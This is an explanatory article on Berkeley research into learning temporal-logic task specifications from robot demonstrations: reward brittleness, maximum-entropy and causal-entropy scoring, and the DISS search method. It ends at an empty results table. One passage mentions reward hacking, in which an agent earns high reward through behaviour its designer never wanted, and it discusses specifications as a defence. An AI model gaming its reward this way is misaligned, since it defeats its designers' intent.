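# Learning task specifications from demonstrations: the Berkeley work begun under the VeHICaL project

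## Representing the task as a pass/fail rule instead of a reward

Specification inference from demonstrations is the problem of watching an agent act and working out which pass/fail rule it was trying to satisfy. The agent may be a person steering a robot, or another machine. The inferred rule is written as a temporal logic formula or a small automaton, which planning software can follow and verification software can check. The subject draws on inverse reinforcement learning, which is used to infer a numerical reward from behaviour, and on grammatical inference, which is used to infer a formal language from usually labelled strings.

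Much of the work comes from the University of California, Berkeley, where it grew out of VeHICaL (Verified Human Interfaces, Control, and Learning for Semi-Autonomous Systems), a project that the US National Science Foundation began funding in September 2016. Murray (2017), in *CPS*, describes the aim as designing a machine's controller and its human interface together, with provable guarantees, for systems such as cars that share control with a driver and drones that work with an operator. The project was originally due to end in August 2021. In *VeHICaL*, a later slide deck, Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues give the end date as August 2023 and list members at Berkeley, Caltech, Princeton and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. In *Specifications from Demonstrations*, the doctoral thesis that collects the results, Vazquez-Chanlatte (2022) credits VeHICaL with inspiring the idea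 of learning task specifications from demonstrations. Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues, in *CPS*, another deck from the project, introduced the work with the question of how people and machines can hand off control "reliably and intuitively".

### The robot, the grid and the rule

The Berkeley papers share one small example, in which a robot moves north, south, east or west on a grid of coloured tiles. Yellow tiles recharge it, red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water and brown tiles dry it off. The robot must reach a yellow tile without ever touching a red one, and if it steps in water it must visit a brown tile before it recharges.

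The standard model for such a setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each next state. Those probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the current state. On the grid, the state is the robot's tile. In one version, wind pushes the robot down a tile with probability 1/32 whatever it does, so the same action can lead to different tiles. An ordinary MDP also has a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, and the agent looks for a policy (a way of choosing actions) that maximizes the expected total reward. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually shrinks later rewards, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t.

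Inverse reinforcement learning takes an agent's behaviour and finds the reward function that the agent appears to pursue. Too many reward functions fit the same behaviour, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so researchers add a further principle to choose among them, most often maximum entropy.

In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017), presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2018, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues proposed inferring a specification instead of a reward. A trace is a sequence of states and actions with a fixed length of τ steps. With state set S and action set A, the set of possible traces is (S × A)^τ. A specification φ is any subset of these traces. Traces in the subset satisfy the specification, and all others violate it. Equivalently, φ is a function that gives 1 to a satisfying trace and 0 to any other,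 so it can be seen as an unusual reward that is assigned once, to the whole trace.

A demonstration is a trace that an agent produced while trying to satisfy the specification. Unlike a labelled example, it isn't marked as passing or failing, and it may fail, for example because of a gust of wind or a mistake by the demonstrator. The learner also needs a concept class, which is the set of candidate specifications it will consider.

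Subsets of (S × A)^τ are much too large to list, so the authors write them in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators about time. Three are enough here. "Historically a", written H a, holds when a has been true at every step so far. "Once a", written P a, holds when a was true at some step so far. "a since b", written a S b, holds when a has been true at every step after the last time b was. Recharging while avoiding lava becomes

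H(¬red) ∧ P(yellow)

and the drying rule becomes

H((yellow ∧ P blue) ⇒ (¬blue S brown)).

The formula means that whenever the robot was on yellow after touching blue, it had visited brown since it last touched blue.

The same rules can be written as a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence of symbols one at a time and accepts or rejects the whole sequence. For the drying rule, the symbols are tile colours and three states are enough: dry, wet and failed. Blue moves the machine from dry to wet, brown moves it back, and yellow moves it from wet to failed, where it stays. The machine accepts any sequence that leaves it in the dry or wet state. A second three-state machine covers recharging and lava, and a trace satisfies the full task when both machines accept it.

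The drying rule needs memory because the robot's current tile doesn't show whether it is wet. If one robot reaches a yellow tile over dry land and another arrives still wet from crossing water, only the second has broken the rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues count two bits of history: whether the robot is wet now, and whether it has ever recharged while wet. The second bit is needed because drying off afterwards does not undo the violation.

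### The case against state-based rewards

The 2018 paper gives three criticisms of Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state. The first is that they have no memory. The standard fix is to enlarge the state until it contains the relevant history, which a designer can do easily if they already know that wetness matters. But a learner who does not know which facts about the past matter would have to keep all of them. With four moves available, there are more than a million move sequences of length ten, and the number grows exponentially with length.

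Rewards also combine badly. Suppose one reward gives 10 for recharging and a separately learned one subtracts 5 for recharging while wet. The sum is still positive, so a robot with no drying tile nearby may recharge wet. Whether it does depends on the relative scales of the two rewards and on the discount, which have little to do with the intended task. Two specifications combine by intersection, which gives a trace the smaller of its two scores, so it scores 1 only if it passes both. Taking the larger score gives "do A or B", and max(1 − φ_A, φ_B) gives "if A then B". Other researchers have developed more principled ways to combine rewards, but Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that these only bound how far the agent falls short of optimising both rewards together, and an agent within that bound can still step into lava.

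The Berkeley researchers illustrate brittleness in more detail than their other objections to rewards. They removed the water and drying tiles, reducing the task to "recharge and avoid lava", and ran maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on the demonstrations, with features for lava, recharge tiles and wetness. An agent that maximised the learned reward with a discount of 0.69 avoided the lava and recharged. They then deleted only the top-left recharge tile. With the same reward and discount, the agent now went through lava to reach another recharge tile, although a safe route existed.

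Suppose, for example, that recharging earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, while touching a lava tile subtracts 2. One recharge tile is three safe steps away. The robot can reach a second in four steps, touching lava on the second step, or in eight steps by a safe detour.

| Route | Value at discount 0.69 | Value at discount 0.95 | Pass/fail rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near tile, 3 safe steps | 3.29 | 8.57 | pass |
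| Far tile through lava, 4 steps | 1.31 | 6.34 | fail |
| Far tile by the safe detour, 8 steps | 0.51 | 6.63 | pass |

While the near tile exists, the robot goes there and the reward seems fine. Without that tile, the lava route scores higher than the detour, because with a discount of 0.69 a reward eight steps away loses about 95 per cent of its value. Raising the discount to 0.95 makes the detour score higher. "Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations" grants that a better discount would fix its example, but objects that someone would have to notice the fault and retune by hand, which defeats the purpose of learning the task automatically.

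A discount of 0.69 has the same effect as an episode that ends at each step with probability 0.31. (The thesis's introduction gives the ending probability as 0.69, apparently by mistake; a footnote in its fourth chapter gives the correct figure.) Under this interpretation, a robot following the pass/fail rule has about a 5 per cent chance of completing the detour and no chance of satisfying the rule if it crosses lava, so it takes the detour.

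The example is a persuasive argument against learned rewards but a weaker one against rewards in general. If the penalty for lava is 4 instead of 2, the invented reward works on both grids at a discount of 0.69. But demonstrations on the first grid give the learner little reason to prefer 4 to 2, because the sensible route there didn't involve choosing between crossing lava and walking a long way.

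In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, or an ordering of trajectories. For each, they proved that some tasks have no Markov reward that captures them. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. A simpler example has two states and two actions, and accepts only the policies that use each action in exactly one state. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the two unacceptable policies, which repeat an action, are optimal too. The researchers also drew random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states and actions, and in nearly every condition they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward.

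They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This is a more severe version of the lava problem. However, they gave a polynomial-time procedure that finds a suitable reward for a given finite environment whenever one exists, so a designer who knows the environment exactly can at least find out whether the task has one.

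### What a pass/fail rule gives up

Most of this is an argument for memory, which does not require pass/fail verdicts. A reward machine is a finite automaton that gives numerical rewards based on the history so far. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) equates its expressive power with that of regular expressions, which describe exactly the languages that DFAs recognise. A reward machine can therefore track wetness as well as a DFA can, and it can assign a reward of any size. The case for allowing only 0 and 1 has to rest on clean composition and robustness to change.

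A pass/fail rule cannot directly express "run as fast as possible", because speed is a matter of degree. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argue that a preference for speed often emerges without being specified. For example, a runner might be given the rule "win the race" and have some chance of falling into a losing state at every time step. If that chance is 1 per cent, a runner who needs 100 steps finishes 37 per cent of the time and one who needs 50 steps finishes 61 per cent of the time, so the faster policy is more likely to satisfy the rule.

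The reply works only when the hazard is real. On a course with no rivals and no risk, walking passes just as surely as sprinting if it finishes within the time limit. Vazquez-Chanlatte applies the same idea to other preferences. If a battery drains at random, shorter routes are more likely to succeed, and if the agent might slip, so are routes that keep clear of obstacles. But these preferences then depend on the model of the world, where a badly chosen slip probability can distort behaviour much as a badly chosen reward would. Vazquez-Chanlatte acknowledges in the thesis that specifications used in this way inherit many of the problems of Markovian rewards along with their strengths. The specification still determines which traces are acceptable, and risk only affects how the ways of producing an acceptable trace are ranked.

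*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective and proves that linear temporal logic and Markov rewards can each express orderings of policies that the other cannot. One advantage of the logic depends on infinitely long runs, where a tiny change in a policy can turn certain success into certain failure. The Berkeley specifications lack this advantage because they cover traces of fixed length, but the advantage the paper found for rewards still applies in full. In a world without chance, a pass/fail rule cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies, because each either passes or fails and at least two must tie. Suppose one robot recharges safely, another stops on an empty tile and a third drives into lava. The recharge rule ranks the last two equally, though most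 owners would much prefer the stranded robot to the destroyed one. And if every route to a recharge tile crosses lava, all behaviour fails and the rule gives no basis for choosing one policy over another.

Vazquez-Chanlatte's thesis makes the larger claim that stating the set of acceptable behaviours outright "eliminates entire classes" of reward-hacking bugs, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designer never wanted. The abstract narrows this to bugs that come from combining rewards ad hoc or from small changes in the dynamics. For those, the claim seems right as long as some acceptable behaviour remains possible. For example, the lava route fails at every discount factor, and no bonus for recharging can make up for breaking the drying rule.

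None of that protects against a rule that is wrong from the start. If the drying clause is left out, a robot that recharges while wet passes on this grid and on every other. According to the thesis, formal specifications are "by no means a panacea", even domain experts find it hard to express their intent in them, and specifying the wrong behaviour is "still possible - if not inevitable". Even a correct rule keeps its meaning across settings only where everyone shares the vocabulary of colours and events it was written in. Many systems also have no written specification, and the behaviour of people and machines is then often the only evidence of what anyone intended.

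## Scoring a candidate rule against the demonstrations

The Berkeley papers use Bayes' rule to compare candidate specifications. The probability of a specification, given the demonstrations, is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood. The likelihood is the probability that someone attempting that specification would have produced those demonstrations, so computing it requires a prediction of how an imperfect agent pursues a given specification. Counting how many demonstrations satisfy a specification isn't enough, because one that accepts every trace would get a perfect score without explaining the behaviour. A demonstration may also violate the correct specification because of a disturbance such as a gust of wind.

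### The 2018 score

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues based their prediction on the principle of maximum entropy. Among all the probability distributions that fit the known facts, it selects the one with the highest entropy, which is the least committed to anything else. The facts here are the transition probabilities of the world and the demonstrator's competency p, the probability that the demonstrator satisfies the rule. The resulting probability of a trace ξ is

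Pr(ξ) = w(ξ) · exp(λφ(ξ)) / Z.

Here w(ξ) is the product of the transition probabilities along the trace, φ(ξ) is 1 if the trace satisfies the candidate rule and 0 if it doesn't, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The rationality coefficient λ sets how strongly the distribution favours satisfying traces.

Because φ has only two values, λ can be eliminated. Let W be the total weight of the satisfying traces and W′ that of the violating ones. Then Z = e^λ·W + W′, and matching the competency requires e^λ·W/Z = p. The satisfying traces therefore have total probability p and the violating traces 1 − p, divided within each group in proportion to weight. Uniformly random actions give the same proportions within each group, but the satisfying traces have total probability q = W/(W + W′), the random satisfaction rate. So the model makes each satisfying trace p/q times as likely as it is under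 random behaviour, and each violating trace (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as likely.

If N of m demonstrations satisfy the rule, their log likelihood relative to random behaviour is

N ln(p/q) + (m − N) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The learner doesn't know p, so the researchers estimate it as N/m, which gives

score = m · [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability p and one with probability q. It is zero when p = q and grows as they move apart in either direction. But a rule and its negation get the same score. For example, a rule that random actions satisfy 90 per cent of the time and demonstrators never satisfy scores as well as its negation. The researchers therefore assume that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance, and give zero probability to any rule for which p is below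 q.

With five demonstrations, the score works out as follows for three invented rules:

| Demonstrations that pass | Random satisfaction rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.1 | 11.5 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.02 | 13.2 |

The third rule scores highest despite the failure. Random actions would satisfy it only once in fifty attempts, so the four successes are hard to attribute to chance, and they outweigh the penalty of 1.6 for the one failure. The scores are natural logarithms, so the third rule's lead of 1.7 over the second makes it about five times as probable if the two were equally plausible beforehand.

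Vazquez-Chanlatte's thesis shows that this score generalises the "size principle" from research on how people learn concepts. Suppose someone draws numbers from a hidden set between 1 and 100 and gets 10, 40 and 70. Both "even numbers" (fifty members) and "multiples of ten" (ten members) fit. Each draw is five times as likely under the smaller set, so three draws favour it by a factor of 125. In a deterministic world, q is proportional to the number of traces that satisfy the rule, and the score favours small sets for the same reason.

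The same preference leads to overfitting. On a deterministic grid, a rule that accepts only the five demonstrated sequences, out of roughly a million possible in ten moves, scores 61. This is far higher than the score of any sensible rule in the table, but the rule is no use for deciding what to do elsewhere. The likelihood must therefore be combined with a prior that penalises long descriptions, or the concept class must exclude such rules.

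The 2018 score also needs only two numbers for each rule, p and q. Checking the demonstrations against the rule gives p. Finding q requires counting the traces that satisfy the rule. This problem is #P-complete in general and has no known efficient algorithm, but on the researchers' grid each count took 0.4 seconds on average.

### Why the score fails when chance matters

The 2018 formula raises the probability of every satisfying trace by the same factor, whether the agent chose well or got lucky, so it treats random events such as the wind as if the agent partly controlled them.

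A single decision shows the error. An agent chooses between action A, which succeeds with probability 0.9, and action B, which succeeds with probability 0.5. With λ = 5, the formula multiplies the weight of each successful outcome by e^5, or about 148, and gives an overall success probability of 0.997, although no policy can do better than 0.9. The model also predicts that the agent picks A only 64 per cent of the time, because it gives B a near-certain chance of success too.

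Choosing λ to match a realistic success rate hides the problem without fixing it. If the agent succeeds 85 per cent of the time, the fitted model predicts that it picks A 57 per cent of the time. A real agent that picked A that often would succeed only 73 per cent of the time. The model still reaches 85 per cent because it raises B's chance of success from 50 to 71 per cent and A's from 90 to 96.

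Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces this optimism to how such a model values an action when its outcome is uncertain. The model exponentiates the value of each possible next state, averages the results and takes the logarithm, so one excellent outcome can dominate several terrible ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that the agent "implicitly assumes it can influence the dynamics".

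Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with higher stakes. A slow path leads to a goal worth 1 with certainty. A shortcut leads there half the time, and otherwise to a state worth −100. The safe path always has the higher expected return, but the model treats the agent as able to choose the shortcut's good outcome for a fixed penalty of ln 2, about 0.69. If the discount factor is small enough, the model predicts that the agent will take the shortcut. They also explain the error in terms of entropy. The entropy of a whole trace includes randomness in the world as well as in the agent's choices, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain results.

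None of this matters in a deterministic world, or for an agent that commits to its moves in advance. But even a light wind makes reactions important. If the wind makes the robot slip with probability 1/32 at each step, about 27 per cent of ten-step episodes contain at least one slip, after which a sensible robot changes course.

### Predicting choices without predicting luck

In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, released in 2019 and presented at the Computer Aided Verification conference in 2020, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia replaced the demonstrator model with one based on the principle of maximum causal entropy, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues had introduced in 2010. Among the policies that satisfy the rule at the observed rate, the new model uses the one whose actions are most random, given only what the agent has seen when it acts. *Maximum Entropy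 Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the same principle to inferring rewards, and explains "causal" as meaning that each action depends only on past states.

The policy comes from working backwards from the end of the episode. Because the rule may depend on history, the calculation gives a value V to each history ξ (the states and actions so far) and a value Q to each action a that the agent could take next:

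- At the end of the episode, V(ξ) = λφ(ξ), which is λ if the rule holds and 0 if it doesn't.
- Where chance decides, Q(ξ, a) is the average of V over the possible next histories, weighted by their probabilities.
- Where the agent decides, V(ξ) = ln Σ exp(Q(ξ, a)), summed over the available actions.
- The agent takes action a with probability exp(Q(ξ, a) − V(ξ)).

These are the soft Bellman equations. The sum of exponentials is a "soft" maximum, and replacing it with an ordinary maximum gives the standard method for finding an optimal policy. At λ = 0 the agent acts at random, and as λ grows its behavior approaches the optimal policy. The important change from the older model is the use of a plain average at chance steps, which leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged.

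For the single decision with λ = 5, action A has a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and B has a value of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The agent picks A with probability e^4.5/(e^4.5 + e^2.5), which is 88 per cent, and succeeds 85 per cent of the time overall.

To score a demonstration, the learner multiplies the probabilities of the actions taken and of the transitions that followed. The transition probabilities are the same under every rule, so they cancel when the learner compares rules. Bad luck then counts against no rule, and good luck counts for none. If both models have a success rate of about 85 per cent, a single observation changes the likelihood of the rule, relative to random behaviour, by these factors:

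| Observation | 2018 model | Causal model |
|---|---|---|
| A, success | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| A, failure | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| B, success | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| B, failure | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The 2018 model's score depends only on the outcome, while the causal model's depends only on the choice. The choice is better evidence of what the agent was trying to do, because an agent that picks A and fails has still done what someone pursuing the rule would usually do.

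Chance also weakens the preference for overly strict rules. Vazquez-Chanlatte points out in the thesis that making a rule accept fewer traces makes the demonstrated actions look more like the only good moves, but can also make them look risky. If a rule accepts only the exact path the robot took, a single slip breaks it, so it is harder to explain why the robot would walk along a windy ledge.

The learner still has to find λ. The probability of success rises with λ, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia use bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval known to contain the answer. For a target of 0.85 in the single decision, λ = 4 gives 0.833, which is too low, and λ = 8 gives 0.884, which is too high. The midpoint, 6, gives 0.867, and the next midpoint, 5, gives 0.852. The number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

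A few demonstrations give an unreliable estimate of the target competency. Five successes out of five suggest a competency of 1, which no policy can reach if a gust could ruin any attempt. Vazquez-Chanlatte recommends assuming a value for the competency when there are few demonstrations and estimating it from the data when there are many. The choice of 1 and 0 as the values of success and failure doesn't affect the policy, because any two different numbers give the same policy once λ is fitted.

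### Merging equivalent histories

A direct calculation would need a tree of every possible history. If the robot has four moves to choose from at each of ten steps, and may or may not slip on each move, the tree has 8^10 leaves, more than a billion. But many branches are equivalent. Under "avoid lava", for example, every continuation fails once the robot has touched lava, so one "fail" leaf can replace the whole subtree.

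Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia use a binary decision diagram, a standard data structure for compactly storing functions of yes/no inputs. They encode each move in bits and each chance event as a series of fair coin flips. With four possible moves and a slip probability of 1/32, each step takes two bits for the move and five for the slip, so a ten-step episode is a string of 70 bits. Following these bits in order through the diagram leads to 1 if the rule holds and 0 if it doesn't. Merging identical subgraphs and skipping any bit that makes no difference to the result keep the diagram small. The software can build it by combining smaller diagrams for the world and the rule, so it never builds the full tree.

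Skipping the agent's decisions requires a correction. If four actions all lead to the value α, their soft maximum is α + ln 4, so each skipped move adds ln 4 to the value. Skipped coin flips add nothing, because averaging equal values leaves the value unchanged. According to the thesis, leaving out the correction made no qualitative difference to its later experiments.

Demonstrations record states, but the diagram takes coin flips as input, so a logic solver finds flips that would have produced each observed transition. The software can then follow the demonstration through the diagram and add up the log probabilities of the demonstrated actions.

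The size of the diagram is at most

τ · (log₂|A| + k) · 2^k · |A| · |S| · |S_φ|,

where τ is the number of steps, |A| the number of actions, k the number of coin flips per step, |S| the number of states and |S_φ| the number of states in an automaton that tracks the rule. The bound grows linearly with the length of the episode, whereas the tree grows exponentially. It is very loose, though. For an 8 × 8 grid with the encoding above, it allows 573,440 nodes for every state of the automaton, and the diagrams in the paper's experiment have fewer than 2,000 nodes in total.

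Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia acknowledge that linear growth isn't surprising "with hind sight". If the learner already has a small automaton for the rule, it can combine that automaton with the world and a step counter and run the same equations on the result, which also grows linearly. Using diagrams gives a smaller representation, found automatically. If a rule needs an automaton with exponentially many states, the bound doesn't keep the representation small.

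### The 2020 experiments

For the first test, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia used an 8 × 8 version of the recharging grid, where the robot slips left with probability 1/32. They supplied six unlabelled demonstrations of the full task, with a limit of ten steps. Five succeeded, but in the sixth the robot kept slipping and couldn't dry off in time. They then scored eight candidate rules, fitting λ separately for each.

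| Candidate rule | Log likelihood relative to random behaviour | Nodes in diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Anything goes | 0 | 1 |
| Avoid lava | −22 | 1,797 |
| Recharge | 5 | 1,628 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 | 850 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 | 523 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 | 1,913 |
| Recharge and don't recharge while wet | 15 | 1,842 |
| All three (the true rule) | 27 | 577 |

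The true rule scored highest despite the failed demonstration. It scored 12 higher than the runner-up, which omits the lava clause, so the demonstrations are about 160,000 times as likely under the true rule. Each diagram took two seconds or less to build. The explicit alternative would need 2,560 entries for every state of the automaton that tracks the rule. Five states are enough for the full task, so it would need 12,800 entries, compared with 577 nodes in the diagram.

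The causal model scores "avoid lava" alone below having no rule at all, which could not happen under the 2018 formula, where a rule that every demonstration satisfies never scores below zero. The score is probably low because an agent that cared only about lava would have no reason to walk past it towards a recharge tile. Two of the three clauses score badly alone, yet the combination of all three scores best, so a search that kept only the clauses that did well individually would discard most of the right answer.

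The result is encouraging but small. The researchers chose the eight candidates themselves and included the true rule, so the test shows that the score can be used to recognise a good explanation, but not that a learner could find one. They also left the prior aside, although they call good priors "essential" for avoiding overfitting.

Their second test compared the two models on a single failed demonstration, in which a robot heads for a recharge tile but wind blows it off course. Episodes lasted 15 steps, the slip probability was again 1/32, and the researchers fixed the competency at 0.9. Estimating it from one failure would have given 0, and the 2018 method would have ruled out the true rule immediately. The causal model gave the true rule more than three times the likelihood of "avoid lava", "recharge" or random behaviour.

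The older model ranked the true rule last. Its relative log likelihoods were −2.83 for "avoid lava", −3.16 for "recharge" and −3.17 for the true rule. (These match the 2018 formula if they are base-2 logarithms. With natural logarithms, the formula could not give a value below −2.30 here.) The true rule came last because a violating trace scores (1 − p)/(1 − q). With p fixed, this score falls as q falls, so a failed demonstration always counts most heavily against the strictest rule it violates, whatever the agent was trying to do. The last two rules differ negligibly. The more serious failure is that the model rated all three as less likely than random behaviour, although the robot was plainly heading somewhere.

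A factor of three from one failed attempt is useful but weak evidence. A prior that favoured "avoid lava" over the longer true rule by more than that factor could reverse the ranking.

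## Searching for the rule that best explains the behaviour

A learner that can score eight hand-picked rules still needs a way to find its own candidates. There are infinitely many DFAs, and even the small ones are numerous. A machine with n states that reads k symbols has n^(kn) possible transition tables and 2^n sets of accepting states. With the grid's four colours, there are about 4 million three-state machines and 3 × 10^15 five-state machines, although many of them recognise the same language. The planner that Vazquez-Chanlatte used in the thesis takes 4 to 10 seconds per DFA, so scoring just the three-state machines would take at least six months.

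The amount of memory the rule needs is also unknown, so the learner can't fix the number of states in advance. A method that infers rewards can follow a gradient, adjusting its parameters slightly to make the demonstrations more likely, but a DFA has no such parameters. Redirecting a single transition can change how it classifies infinitely many sequences.

### Ordering candidates by implication

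The 2018 method starts from a finite list of candidate rules and avoids scoring most of them. If one rule implies another, random actions satisfy the stricter rule no more often than the looser one. Suppose every demonstration satisfies both "never touch red" and the stricter "never touch red or blue". Both rules then have the same observed success rate. The score rises as the random satisfaction rate falls, so the stricter rule scores at least as well. The learner can discard the looser rule without the slow step of computing its random satisfaction rate.

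Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues arrange the candidate rules in a diagram with an arrow from each rule to the rules it implies. The search begins at "false", which no trace satisfies, and works towards looser rules. At each rule, it counts the demonstrations that satisfy the rule. If just as many satisfy an immediately stricter rule, the search moves on. Otherwise, it computes the random satisfaction rate and compares the rule's score with the best so far.

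In the experiment, the robot already had the rule "recharge and avoid lava", and the search had to infer a missing requirement from five demonstrations. A short grammar over the four colours produced 930 candidates, including odd ones such as "be wet before entering lava". The search returned exactly the missing drying rule in about 95 seconds. It spent about 69 of those seconds computing 172 random satisfaction rates, at an average of 0.4 seconds each. Scoring all 930 candidates would have taken more than six minutes.

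The researchers built the diagram beforehand, using a logic solver to check which formulas imply which. They say this step may be slow, without giving a time, but it only has to be done once for each set of colours, because implication doesn't depend on the grid or the wind. More seriously, the shortcut depends on the 2018 score. Under the causal model, a stricter rule can score worse, so the learner can't safely discard the looser one.

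### Other searches over formulas

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, used genetic programming, which repeatedly varies a population of formulas and keeps the better ones. They judged each formula by its complexity and its violation cost, which is the smallest number of time steps one must delete from a trace to make it satisfy the formula, with later steps discounted. They compared the demonstrator's violation cost with that of random behaviour. Unlike a pass/fail verdict, this measure can distinguish a robot that was wet for one step from one that was wet throughout. One version scores what actually happened, and another scores what the demonstrator could have expected to happen. The Berkeley group later made the same distinction with the causal model. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues object that the method is slow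 even on a problem with two states and two actions, because it explicitly combines the world with an automaton for each formula.

In 2018, Shah, Kamath and colleagues published a Bayesian method that represents a task as several logical statements joined by "and". As Vazquez-Chanlatte describes it, the likelihood depends on how many statements the task contains. More statements usually mean fewer acceptable traces, so this resembles the Berkeley preference for rules that random behaviour seldom satisfies. The method enumerates candidates in its chosen syntax.

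*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) assumes that the demonstrator satisfies the formula while keeping some quantity, such as effort, fairly low. A formula is then a poor explanation if the demonstrator could have satisfied it while keeping that quantity much lower. Their example is a robot barista that must fill a cup, grasp it and deliver it without tilting it. From successful demonstrations alone, the method learns both the logical structure and the regions of space where each basic condition holds, using the mathematical conditions that any locally optimal trajectory meets. Under mild assumptions, it returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations. The researchers tested it on a robot arm with seven joints and on a quadrotor, both much more realistic than a coloured grid. The Berkeley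 methods must be given the regions, which are the grid's colours, but they tolerate failed demonstrations and random events.

### Relabelling the path not taken

Learning a small DFA from labelled sequences is a well-studied problem that is NP-hard, but logic solvers handle modest cases well. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method, DISS, that turns learning from demonstrations into a series of these easier problems. DISS guesses labels for paths the demonstrator did not take, and chooses those paths by looking for surprising moments in the demonstrations.

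In the main example, a robot tries to move left, but wind pushes it down into water. The robot then detours to a drying tile before heading for a recharge tile. If the current candidate rule is "recharge and avoid lava", the detour is surprising, because a direct route from the water to a recharge tile was available. DISS labels the direct route a failure and looks for a DFA that rejects it.

To find such moments, DISS considers every point along the demonstration where a path could have departed from it. At each point it summarises the untaken options in one number, V, using the causal model's soft maximum where the robot chose and its plain average where chance decided. These numbers are enough to determine how probable the demonstrated actions were, and the surprise changes smoothly with them. DISS therefore has a gradient after all, although it is a gradient in the values of untaken paths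 and not in the DFA itself. For one demonstration and a departure point k, it is

∂(surprise)/∂V_k = Σ (p_ik − p_jk),

where the sum runs over the demonstrated actions, each leading from a point i to the next point j, and p_xk is the probability that an agent at x follows the demonstration as far as k and leaves it there.

The robot's action at k contributes a positive term, because attractive alternatives make that action harder to explain. Earlier actions contribute negative terms, because good options further along make those actions more sensible. A positive total suggests that the candidate accepts some departing path that it should reject, and a negative total suggests that it rejects one it should accept. For instance, a robot that slips while walking along a ledge may still have an acceptable way to finish the task.

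Suppose each route is a single choice and the rationality coefficient is 10. If the direct route would succeed 95 per cent of the time and the detour 80 per cent, their values are 9.5 and 8, and the model gives the detour an 18 per cent probability of being chosen. The gradient at that point is 0.82. If the direct route always counts as a failure, its value drops to 0 and the detour is almost certain to be chosen.

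A round of DISS goes as follows:

1. A solver lists small DFAs that fit the current labels, and DISS samples one of them, favouring the smallest.
2. The planner computes how someone pursuing that rule would behave, which gives the surprise and its gradient.
3. DISS decides whether to keep the new DFA and its labels by comparing its energy (description length plus weighted surprise) with that of the previous one.
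4. If it keeps them, it picks a departure point with a large gradient, samples a likely path that leaves there, and reverses that path's label.

The 2021 paper's formula for picking a departure point has a minus sign, which would favour the points with the smallest gradients. Vazquez-Chanlatte's thesis omits the minus sign, which matches the reasoning in both texts. Without it, the probability of picking a point is proportional to exp(|gradient|/β). With the 2021 setting of β = 1/500, a gradient larger by 0.01 makes a point about 150 times as likely to be picked.

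Suppose DISS has marked "blue, yellow" as a failure, and "yellow" and "blue, brown, yellow" as successes. A two-state machine fits all three labels: blue moves it from an accepting dry state to a rejecting wet state, and brown moves it back. This machine is close to the drying rule, but it also accepts runs in which the robot recharges while wet and dries off afterwards. Marking "blue, yellow, brown" as a failure rules it out.

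The labels are guesses, so DISS uses simulated annealing to abandon bad ones. This method always accepts a proposal that lowers the energy and sometimes accepts one that raises it, though less often as a "temperature" falls. The temperature falls from about 100 to 1 over 100 rounds, so a proposal that raises the energy by 5 has a 95 per cent chance of acceptance at the start and less than 1 per cent at the end. DISS also returns periodically to one of the best sets of labels it has found.

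One weakness of DISS is that its gradient assumes every action has a distinct effect. If two actions do the same thing, DISS may treat one as taken and the other as a rejected alternative, and can then mark a successful demonstration as a failure. The proposed fix is to treat actions as equivalent until some candidate rule gives them different values.

### How well DISS searches

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested DISS on the 8 × 8 recharging grid. In the first experiment, the learner received two complete, unlabelled demonstrations, one going straight to a recharge tile and one making the detour, and it could propose any DFA over the four colours. In the second, it received only the beginning of the detour but already knew the lava and recharge clauses. To keep the DFAs small, the researchers removed white tiles from the sequences and merged repeated colours.

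They compared DISS with two baselines. One enumerated DFAs from the smallest up and could restrict itself to those that accept the demonstrations. The other was DISS with departure points picked uniformly at random. DISS found low-energy DFAs in far fewer iterations than either, taking fewer than six in the second experiment. In the first, the largest improvement came at about iteration 15, when it discovered that lava means permanent failure. The differences in running time were smaller:

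| Experiment | DISS | Random departure points | Enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
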